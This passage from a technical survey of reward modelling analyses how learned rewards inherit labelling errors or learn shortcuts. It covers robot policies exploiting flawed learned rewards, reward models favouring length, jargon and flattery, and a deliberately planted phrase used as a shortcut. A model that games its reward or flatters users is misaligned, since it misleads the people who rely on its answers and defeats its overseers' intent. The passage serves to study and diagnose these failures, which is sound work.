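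Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this contrast in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal features of science questions. A weak classifier, which used only some of the features, provided the labels for a student that used all of them. The student could therefore copy the weak classifier perfectly, and it ended up hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random to match the weak classifier's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

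They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a weak classifier with 300 features. The student roughly recovered the classifier's accuracy from before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues ran two further experiments that are relevant to hand-written rules. In the first, which covered a range of language tasks, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts and left the rest correct, so that the labels were again as accurate as a weak model's. The student learned these errors much faster than a weak model's own mistakes. In the second, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak label, so that the student could copy it. Students normally closed about 20% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels, but only 0.2% with the label in the prompt. A word-count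 rule is close to this extreme, because the text contains everything needed to reproduce its labels.

A rule based on which model wrote each answer is harder for a reward model to copy, because the text doesn't directly include that information. When a large model writes a bad answer, the mislabelled pair affects the reward model much as random noise would, which may help explain why ALMoST's reward model beat the length rule. But answers from the different set-ups differ in visible ways, such as length and formatting, and the reward model can learn any labelling errors that correlate with those differences.

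Random errors also do harm. In their robot simulations, Tien and colleagues flipped each preference label with a probability of 10%. The reward models' accuracy on test pairs stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Averaging restores the right order where pairs are plentiful, but a policy in training reaches states where they are scarce, and a small distortion in the reward there may be enough to mislead it.

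### How much better than the labels

The main experiments of Burns and colleagues used small language models as labellers and larger ones as students, all from the GPT-4 family and up to seven orders of magnitude apart in training compute. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak labeller) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak labeller).

In a hypothetical example where the weak labeller is right on 60% of pairs and the strong model on 80%, a student that is right on 62% has recovered 10% of the gap. On language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest ones often recovered more than 50%. In reward modelling, on the private dataset behind ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

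So the students outperformed their labellers, but only slightly in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward modelling and the other tasks as an open question. They found that students agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were correct, so the students were copying mistakes. When the labeller was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. They also observe that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make the student imitate its labeller perfectly and so do no better than it, which is the result p = q again.

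First training the student to predict the text of the answers in the preference data, without using the preferences, raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment added about 5 points, but finding that moment required the true labels, which a designer in this position lacks. Together, the two steps brought recovery to between 30% and 40%.

More hopefully, larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But these were the mistakes of small language models, which seem to be hard for other models to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that strong future models may be much better at predicting the errors of human labellers. The errors of a one-line rule are already easy to predict, so the 10% that Burns and colleagues report is probably optimistic for hand-written rules.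 They also didn't train any policy on these reward models.

Theory gives the same picture. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a regression setting that the student's error is below the labeller's by at least the student's misfit, meaning its remaining error on the weak labels. The student improves on its labeller to the extent that it fails to copy it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, separate the labeller's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For the simplest kind of linear student,

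student's error = A + (the part of the labeller's error that the student can represent),

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The rest of the labeller's error drops out. In one of their examples, two sets of labellers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a labelling rule, because a moderately accurate rule whose mistakes the model can't reproduce may be more useful than an accurate one whose mistakes are easy to learn. Li and Cai also prove that a designer can't tell from unlabelled data which kind of rule they have. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical, yet training on one labeller's output helps in one world and does harm in the other. The designer needs some clean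 labels to tell the two apart. These proofs cover squared error and linear learners, so they don't directly apply to reward models, which use a different loss and learn their own features.

Adding more labels doesn't remove their bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, again for regression, that a student trained on biased labels generally fails to approach the right answer as the data grow. Even when a student can outdo its labeller, the result can depend on the data mix. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study data with a majority group, where a misleading feature correlates with the answer, and a minority group, where it doesn't. With enough labels, the student outdoes its labeller if the minority group makes up the same share of the labeller's and the student's training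 data. If the shares differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels.

Le and colleagues ran the most direct later test on reward models. Using six datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen, they trained small reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on human or AI preference data, had them label more pairs, and trained 8-billion-parameter models on those labels. With plain training, the larger model beat its labeller on the same dataset in all six Llama runs, but in only three of the six Qwen runs. The larger Llama models recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, much more than in the OpenAI experiments. Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the gaps were only about 2 to 5 percentage points wide.

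Le and colleagues then tested each student on datasets from which it had seen no pairs. They stress that gains on the training dataset often transfer poorly, though their figures allow a milder reading of the weak labels' role. The students were more accurate than their labellers in 22 of 24 tests, sometimes by less than a point. They averaged 6.4 points below the strongest comparison model on unfamiliar datasets, but the researchers attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 points remained when the original labels were used, so most of the gap came from the change of dataset.

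A reward model can be better than its labeller, and often is when the labeller is a language model. But none of these experiments shows a reward model discarding a simple rule's systematic error, and the synthetic tests with long prompts and copied labels suggest that it usually won't. The later work also measured pair accuracy and best-of-4 selection, not reinforcement learning. In the padded example, only one in 500 pairs drawn at random from the pool contains a padded answer, so a reward model could have nearly perfect pair accuracy and still lead to a collapse.

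### Training on the rule or on a learned copy

When a rule can score a single answer, designers could train the policy on the rule directly, without a reward model. Word counts and a simulator's coded reward can both be used this way. Other rules can't score new answers. Ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them doesn't work when they all come from the same policy, and a new answer has no upvotes yet. Rules like these need a reward model, which learns the text features that correlated with the answer's source or votes and can then score any new answer on those features.

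As described above, a reward model may improve on the rule it learned from by averaging out the rule's chance errors. A word count has no chance errors, so a model trained on its labels could improve on it only by failing to learn it.

A reward model trained on a rule's labels also makes errors that the rule doesn't. Tien and colleagues used a coded reward to label all their data and also trained policies on that reward, so these policies can be compared directly with those trained on the learned reward models. The tasks were reaching a target with a simulated arm, feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each reward model learned from 52,326 labelled pairs.

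| Task | Test pairs the copy ranked correctly | Success of policy trained on the coded reward | Success of policy trained on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The policies failed because they successfully optimised the learned copy of the coded reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the copy scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the coded reward, while the policy trained on the coded reward scored 124 and 129. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun at high speed. The training data contained a slight correlation between speed and reward, and spinning took the arm to speeds that the data didn't cover.

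Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the size of the losses isn't typical. Their main comparison also used a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The coded reward was sound, so fresh labels on the spinning arm would have marked it as bad. The comparison does show that a learned copy of a rule can agree with it on over 95% of test pairs and still be far worse to optimise.

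The extra step of training a reward model also makes faults harder to trace. If a policy rewarded directly for word count writes 2,000-word answers, the cause is obvious, but if a reward model with billions of parameters leads to the same answers, it could be rewarding length itself, lists, or a thorough tone that usually comes with length. High accuracy on held-out heuristic labels doesn't show which, because it measures agreement with the rule rather than with the goal.

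Designers who can still run the rule on new outputs can use its scores to narrow down whether the fault is in the rule or in the learned reward. If the learned reward rises while the rule's score falls, as in the feeding task, the learned reward no longer matches the rule. If both rise while people find the answers worse, the fault is in the rule. This check doesn't work for rules based on provenance or votes, which don't score the policy's new answers, so designers need fresh human judgements to tell the two faults apart.

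## Shortcuts learned from correct labels

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct, because a label records which item is better but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that scores redness fits these labels as well as one that scores size. A model trained on them may therefore score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

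More labels of this kind don't help. Hwang and colleagues note that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. Here that bit doesn't show whether size or colour determines the preference, because both predict the same answer. Only a pair in which the larger box isn't the red one can distinguish them. Researchers often call this kind of learned shortcut *causal confusion*.

Real datasets usually contain some pairs that contradict the shortcut. But if these pairs are rare in the training data, they are also rare in test data from the same source, so a reward model can get most of them wrong and still have high test accuracy.

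### Three robots with a sound labelling rule

Tien and colleagues' robot experiments are the clearest demonstration of shortcuts learned from correct labels, because the labels came from the same coded reward that defined the intended goal. The learned rewards ranked over 90% of test pairs correctly, but policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the coded reward.

How the team made its training data largely explains this. They trained an expert policy on the coded reward, then recorded it while replacing a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all in steps of 20%. They paired every trajectory with every other, so the dataset's 52,326 pairs came from only 324 trajectories (324 × 323 / 2). Because every trajectory came from this expert, with or without random actions, the dataset has no examples of a robot competently doing something else, which is what a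 policy trained on a flawed reward will do.

The reward model that sent the feeding robot's spoon behind the patient's head received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed coordinates. To recover distance from these, it had to learn that moving the spoon towards the back of the head is good until the spoon reaches the mouth and bad after that. Few training trajectories went past the mouth, so a reward that rose at a constant rate in that direction fitted the labels well. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by computing how the learned reward changed with each input. The slope for this coordinate kept the same sign throughout, but in a correct reward the sign would change as the spoon passed the mouth.

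In the reaching task, the coded reward penalises the distance between fingertip and target and the force the arm uses. It does not include joint speed, but the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved so fast that this weight outweighed everything else. The learned reward correctly scored an arm that folded up without spinning below one that reached the target, but it scored an arm that folded up and spun above both.

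The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Its reward model had put too much weight on the movement of two joints and had learned a signed difference instead of a distance.

### Bad reward or failed training

A policy can do badly because the learned reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. To tell which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on that reward and the other on the coded reward. If the bad policy scores higher, training worked but the reward is wrong; if it scores lower, the reward ranks the two correctly and training failed.

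| Task and number of labelled pairs | Learned reward: policy trained on it | Learned reward: good policy | Coded reward: policy trained on learned reward | Coded reward: good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, 52,326 | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Scratching, 52,326 | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Running, 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| Running, 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

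The test was useful in the running task, where a simulated two-legged robot has to move forward quickly. With 780 pairs, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, as in the other tasks. With 52,326 pairs, it scored the better policy far higher, so the reward was roughly right and the problem was in the policy's training. The policy trained on the learned reward was worse with more data, so anyone who looked only at the policies would have blamed the reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the sound reward to the simplicity of the task. The task's coded reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

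The test needs a policy known to be good, and Tien and colleagues had one only because they could train on the coded reward. Without such a reward, a designer could perhaps use a few human demonstrations instead.

### What made the shortcuts worse

Irrelevant inputs hurt the policy most clearly in the reaching task. The policy improved drastically when the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other inputs that the coded reward ignores, and it got worse as they left more of them in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

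Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1%. In the reaching task, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the policy's average score on the coded reward fell from −13 to −43. The extra trajectories came from the same disturbed expert, so they added little information about how the trained policies behaved.

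Larger reward models weren't reliably better either. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, to compare each learned reward with the coded one. The distance depends on the situations in which the rewards are compared. A larger network was closer to the coded reward than a smaller one in situations from the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

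Besides the random label flips described earlier, the team simulated a person who chooses by Bradley–Terry probabilities and so mostly errs when the two trajectories are about equally good. Fewer than 3% of these labels were wrong, but the policies were much worse. The team also simulated a person who makes no mistakes but skips any pair in which both trajectories are poor. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a full set of perfect labels, yet the policy was again far worse, probably because the skipped pairs would have taught the reward model the differences between bad behaviours. In a real project, asking labellers to skip such pairs would seem a sensible way to save time.

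Results were worse still when a relevant feature was hidden. In one experiment, the feeding reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food, although the labels still depended on it. The robot trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when the reward model could observe everything. That 97% is well above the 60% in the main comparison, so results on this task vary a good deal between set-ups. The missing information did far more harm to learning the reward than to learning the task, since a policy trained on the coded reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

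Scratching failed even with full information, perfect labels, more data, a larger model and no irrelevant inputs. A successful scratch requires contact with the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that without this input, the reward model relies on a few variables that correlate with success throughout a trajectory, because success actually depends on many variables, each of which matters only in certain circumstances.

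A few new labels on the policy's own behaviour, the natural remedy, won't always remove a shortcut. In a small preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took 10 trajectories from the current policy, added preference labels comparing them with the old data and each other, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low, but the policies were still poor. In another small experiment, penalising the policy for leaving the situations covered by the training data also failed, because the policy exploited flaws in the penalty too.

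### Padding, jargon and lists

No one can train a chat assistant on the true reward for comparison, so researchers have to look for shortcuts in the reward model itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's views and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and an original, helps cancel out side effects of the rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

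The team scored the same pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. These models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

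A reward model can strongly favour a feature and still mostly agree with people. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models favoured the flattering version somewhat less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Models and people can therefore favour a feature at similar overall rates and still often disagree on individual pairs.

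When used as judges, the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in roughly 50%. Labels from such judges could therefore introduce a stronger preference for flattery than people have.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human judgements. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, and the vagueness judges were the researchers. With only 100 pairs per feature, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gaps for length and jargon are much larger.

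Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. They conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in the training data.

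That may be right, but these figures don't establish it, because they count only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model learned the jargon imbalance exactly and nothing else distinguished the two answers. The best-fitting gap would be log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18, and the model would score the answer with jargon higher every time. A slight imbalance in the labels can thus become a lopsided preference without any amplification. Even a gap this small can matter to a policy, since under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon over the plain one by about six.

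The imbalances also explain the reward models' preferences for only some of the features. For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlations in the training labels were much the same as in people's judgements of the rewritten pairs. Since those people mostly preferred the shorter answers, the training labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured longer ones. The preference might come from the language models the developers started from, or from another feature that tends to accompany length.

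### A shortcut planted on purpose

Changing the training data and retraining gives stronger evidence than looking for correlations. Yang, Yang and colleagues did this with Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, without changing any labels. They had also trained the underlying language model to use the phrase often. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer predicted which answer was chosen.

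A standard reward model trained on unaltered data ranked 70.6% of the original test pairs correctly, while the one trained on altered data ranked only 59.2% of the altered test pairs correctly. On four other datasets, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.9%.

The phrase was an attractive shortcut because it predicted the training labels well. If the program placed it independently in each answer, exactly one answer contained it in 68% of training pairs, and that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. A reward model that looked only for the phrase and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right about 80% of the time in training, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model that read the answers.

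In the test data, 42% of pairs would have the phrase in exactly one answer. If the reward model always followed the phrase in those pairs and kept its usual accuracy in the others, it would score about 62%. The measured 59.2% is slightly lower, so the model seems to have followed the phrase over nearly everything else when only one answer contained it. Natural shortcuts are rarely this reliable, so the 11.4-point loss is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

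### Which model wrote the answer

Some shortcuts come from how researchers assembled the dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for these in two human-labelled datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. The answers in PRISM, which contains the question about South Africa's president, come from 21 language models, while a single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment.

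Their method compares how a reward model treats a pair that it has trained on with how it treats the same pair when it hasn't. They trained the same small reward model, with about 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 runs and absent from the other 5, with all of a user's pairs kept together. For each pair they calculated

memorisation = average P(chosen beats rejected) when trained on the pair − average P(chosen beats rejected) when not.

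A high value means the reward model gets the pair right only after training on it. The researchers predicted this value from 84 measured properties of the answers, along with information about users and models. The predictions explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each answer was the strongest predictor, with nearly twice the influence of the next one. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have picked up each model's style. It consistently scored some models' answers higher than others', in much the same order as people did. When a person preferred the answer from the usually less popular model, the reward model did moderately worse on pairs it had trained on and much worse on new ones. Trained on human judgements of individual answers, it had learned something close to ALMoST's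 hand-written rule that the better model's answer wins.

In Community Alignment, reward models did much worse on new pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or the topics they discussed. Nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people, and the researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was built. But education and recruitment round almost coincide, so the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that these users made up only 14% of the total and may have had different preferences.

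The reward models also applied some crude patterns too widely. On new pairs, they did well when the person had chosen the longer or more compliant answer, and badly when the person had chosen a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation typically had a brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. Such a reward model would have to memorise a correct but short reply, such as "Cyril Ramaphosa", as an exception.

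Memorisation was highest where people's preferences were strongest, although the researchers had expected a good reward model to memorise the difficult pairs and handle the obvious ones by general rules. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training method required wider score gaps for stronger preferences, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where people did not rate the strength of their preferences.

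Two features of the study probably make it overstate memorisation in practice. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, but accuracy on new pairs peaked after the first, then fell from 65% to 63% for PRISM and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. Each estimate for new pairs also averages only five runs. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters, and they describe their findings as associations, not causes.

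### Telling an inherited error from a learned shortcut

An inherited error and a learned shortcut can look identical in the scores, but they should respond differently to the following tests.

| Test | Inherited error | Learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Have the original person or rule label the disputed pair | Label agrees with the reward model | Label contradicts the reward model |
| Correct the labels on the existing pairs | Error shrinks | Error stays |
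| Add more pairs of the disputed kind with the same labeller | Error stays or grows | Error usually shrinks |
| Train with and without the disputed pair | Wrong both times | Often right after training on it |

Relabelling is the most direct test of whether a reward model inherited a preference from its labels, and it works best on pairs that differ in one feature. The results of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the preference for lists is inherited, since people share it, and that much of the preference for length is not. This assumes that the people who judged the rewritten pairs had the same tastes as those who labelled the training data. They were different people, so a stricter test would have the original labellers judge the rewritten pairs. A word-count rule can do this easily, but rules based on votes or provenance can't label a rewritten text.

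Overall accuracy on held-out labels can't replace these tests, but splitting the held-out pairs by whether the suspected feature agrees with the label can help reveal a shortcut. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs where the longer answer won but on 45% of pairs where the shorter one won, it is relying on length, or something closely tied to it, more than its labels warrant.

Comparing training runs takes a lot of compute, and the result is ambiguous when the reward model matches a pair's label only after training on that pair. The pair may contradict a shortcut, but its label may also be a random error or reflect one user's unusual taste. A flexible model can memorise the pair in each case, so someone still has to read it and decide whether the label was right.

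An error can also come partly from flawed labels and partly from a shortcut. The Skywork labels slightly favoured jargon, while people who saw jargon in isolation mostly rejected it. One possible explanation is that expert answers tend to contain technical terms and the labellers were rewarding the expertise. If so, the labels were sound and jargon is a shortcut. But if the terms themselves impressed some labellers, part of the error is inherited, and pairs that separate jargon from expertise will remove only the part that comes from the shortcut.

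## Response length followed from data to policy

Length is easy to measure in the labels, the reward and the policy's answers, so researchers can follow it through the whole pipeline. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT's labels came from people comparing long answers to open-ended questions, Stack's from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD's from the contrasting prompts used to generate the replies. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model. All the models were based on LLaMA-7B, so the figures describe small models from 2023.

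| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward-model accuracy on held-out labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

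(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

### From the labels to the reward

The first row gives the *length-heuristic agreement*, the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. A dataset whose labels showed no preference for length would score 50%. The labels in all three datasets favour longer answers, though only slightly in WebGPT.

To measure the reward models' preference for length, the team calculated the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged it over many prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises linearly with length, and 0 would mean no linear trend. Comparing only answers to the same prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others.

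The correlations are high but don't follow the length imbalance in the labels. WebGPT's labels agree least with the length heuristic, yet its reward model's scores correlate most with length. One likely reason is that a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, however small that variation is. The WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of held-out pairs, about 6 points better than the length heuristic, so it seems to have learned little besides length, and even a weak preference for length can dominate its scores.

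### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO raised the reward on all three datasets, but it also made the answers longer. Singhal and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing answers of similar length:

1. Sort the answers from the starting policy and the trained policy into bins 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bin, subtract the starting policy's mean reward from the trained policy's.
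3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to the number of answers in it. This is the *non-length reward gain*.
4. Divide it by the total rise in mean reward.

Suppose 90% of answers are short before training and 90% are long afterwards. Long answers score 1 point more than short ones, and the trained policy scores 0.1 points more than the starting policy at either length. The mean reward rises by 0.9 points, of which 0.8 comes from the shift to long answers. The non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

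The measured share of the reward gain that did not come from longer answers was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's starting policy already wrote answers close to the length limit, so it had less room to raise its reward by writing longer ones.

The method needs bins that contain answers from both policies, and standard training left few of these on WebGPT and Stack. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT policy much closer to its original length. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The exact figures are uncertain, but length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

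The analysis also attributes to length the effects of anything that usually comes with it, including useful detail. Two WebGPT examples show why this is a problem. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy padded the answer with discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting policy chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but its long explanation was partly mistaken.

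### A reward that only counts tokens

If reward models mostly track length, a policy trained on length alone should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned reward with

R\*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the answer's length and L is a target. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. The targets for RLCD and Stack were 120 and 250. The formula takes no account of what an answer says.

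A simulated panel of twelve annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, with its mean answer length in brackets.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
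| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting-policy answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, gaps of one or two points between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset, so beating the starting policy is no evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

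The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. The last row controls for this by using the longest of eight ordinary answers, which should also have won if the judges simply preferred length. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those of the length-only policy but won only 48% of comparisons, against 56% for that policy. RLCD shows the same pattern, so the judges' bias toward length can't by itself explain the gains on these two datasets. It might explain the gains on Stack, where the longest of eight did nearly as well as either trained policy.

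Singhal and colleagues suggest that a reward that doesn't depend on content could still improve answers because the KL penalty discourages repetition and other unnatural padding, so the policy reaches its target length by writing more descriptive answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, win rates were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation, but the team didn't test it directly.

The Stack reward rose considerably even among answers of equal length, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned rewards contained only length. It also doesn't show that the two kinds of training produce equally good answers, because the judges compared each policy only with the starting policy, and no people took part.

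### Attempts to remove the preference

The team then intervened at each stage to find where the preference came from. The most direct change to the data was *length balancing*. They grouped pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, then discarded pairs until, for each size of difference, the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. Always picking the longer answer would then be right about half the time.

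They also tried two methods that don't balance lengths. Random pairing added 25% more pairs, in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt and so didn't address the question. Confidence filtering kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the total. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then its correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
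|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Confidence filtering | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Some of that loss may come from the smaller dataset. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting policy. The judges preferred it to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time, which also suggests that they could prefer shorter answers.

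On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. To explain this, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes through the data and recorded the gap between the chosen and rejected scores for each pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the chosen one. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs teaches the model to favour length, and that these pairs still dominate after the data is balanced by length.

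The confident mistakes are good evidence of a learned shortcut, because the labels on those pairs contradict the reward model. The explanation based on easy pairs is less certain. If easy pairs were the main cause, confidence filtering should have helped much more, but on RLCD it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.57. The reward model may have learned something real that correlates with length, such as detail. RLCD's helpful replies may contain more detail than its unhelpful ones even at equal length, and a reward model that rewards detail would still favour longer answers among eight replies to one prompt. The reward model's 73.1% accuracy on held-out labels after balancing suggests that it had learned more than length.

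A weaker correlation didn't always lead to shorter answers. Random pairing reduced the correlation on RLCD to 0.43, but the resulting policy's answers averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard training.

The changes to PPO were a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty and a rule that skipped updates on long answers. Several runs, including those with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, failed because the reward stopped rising. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting policy's, but much of the added length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still chose these answers over the standard ones 49% of the time.

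Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. The team also trained a reward model on human labels for harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the best answer. The correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and PPO on this reward alone did not make answers longer. The team concludes that the reward model is the main source of the length problem.

### Length in current reward models

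Developers have since curated preference data to remove length bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that ignores length should rank the short and padded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

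An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at ranking ordinary correct answers above incorrect ones, but it usually ranked padded correct answers above them. Several newer models instead penalized padding, often scoring a concise incorrect answer above a padded correct one. A language model wrote the padding and may have added clutter or mistakes, so part of that penalty could be deserved.

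One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores on the benchmark's more varied prompts still rose somewhat with length (rank correlation 0.27). Training with it can also make a policy much wordier. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used it to train Qwen3-8B on chat prompts. The average answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With a length control, the score reached 92.8 at 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer answers. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark became 2.7 times as long without the control, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

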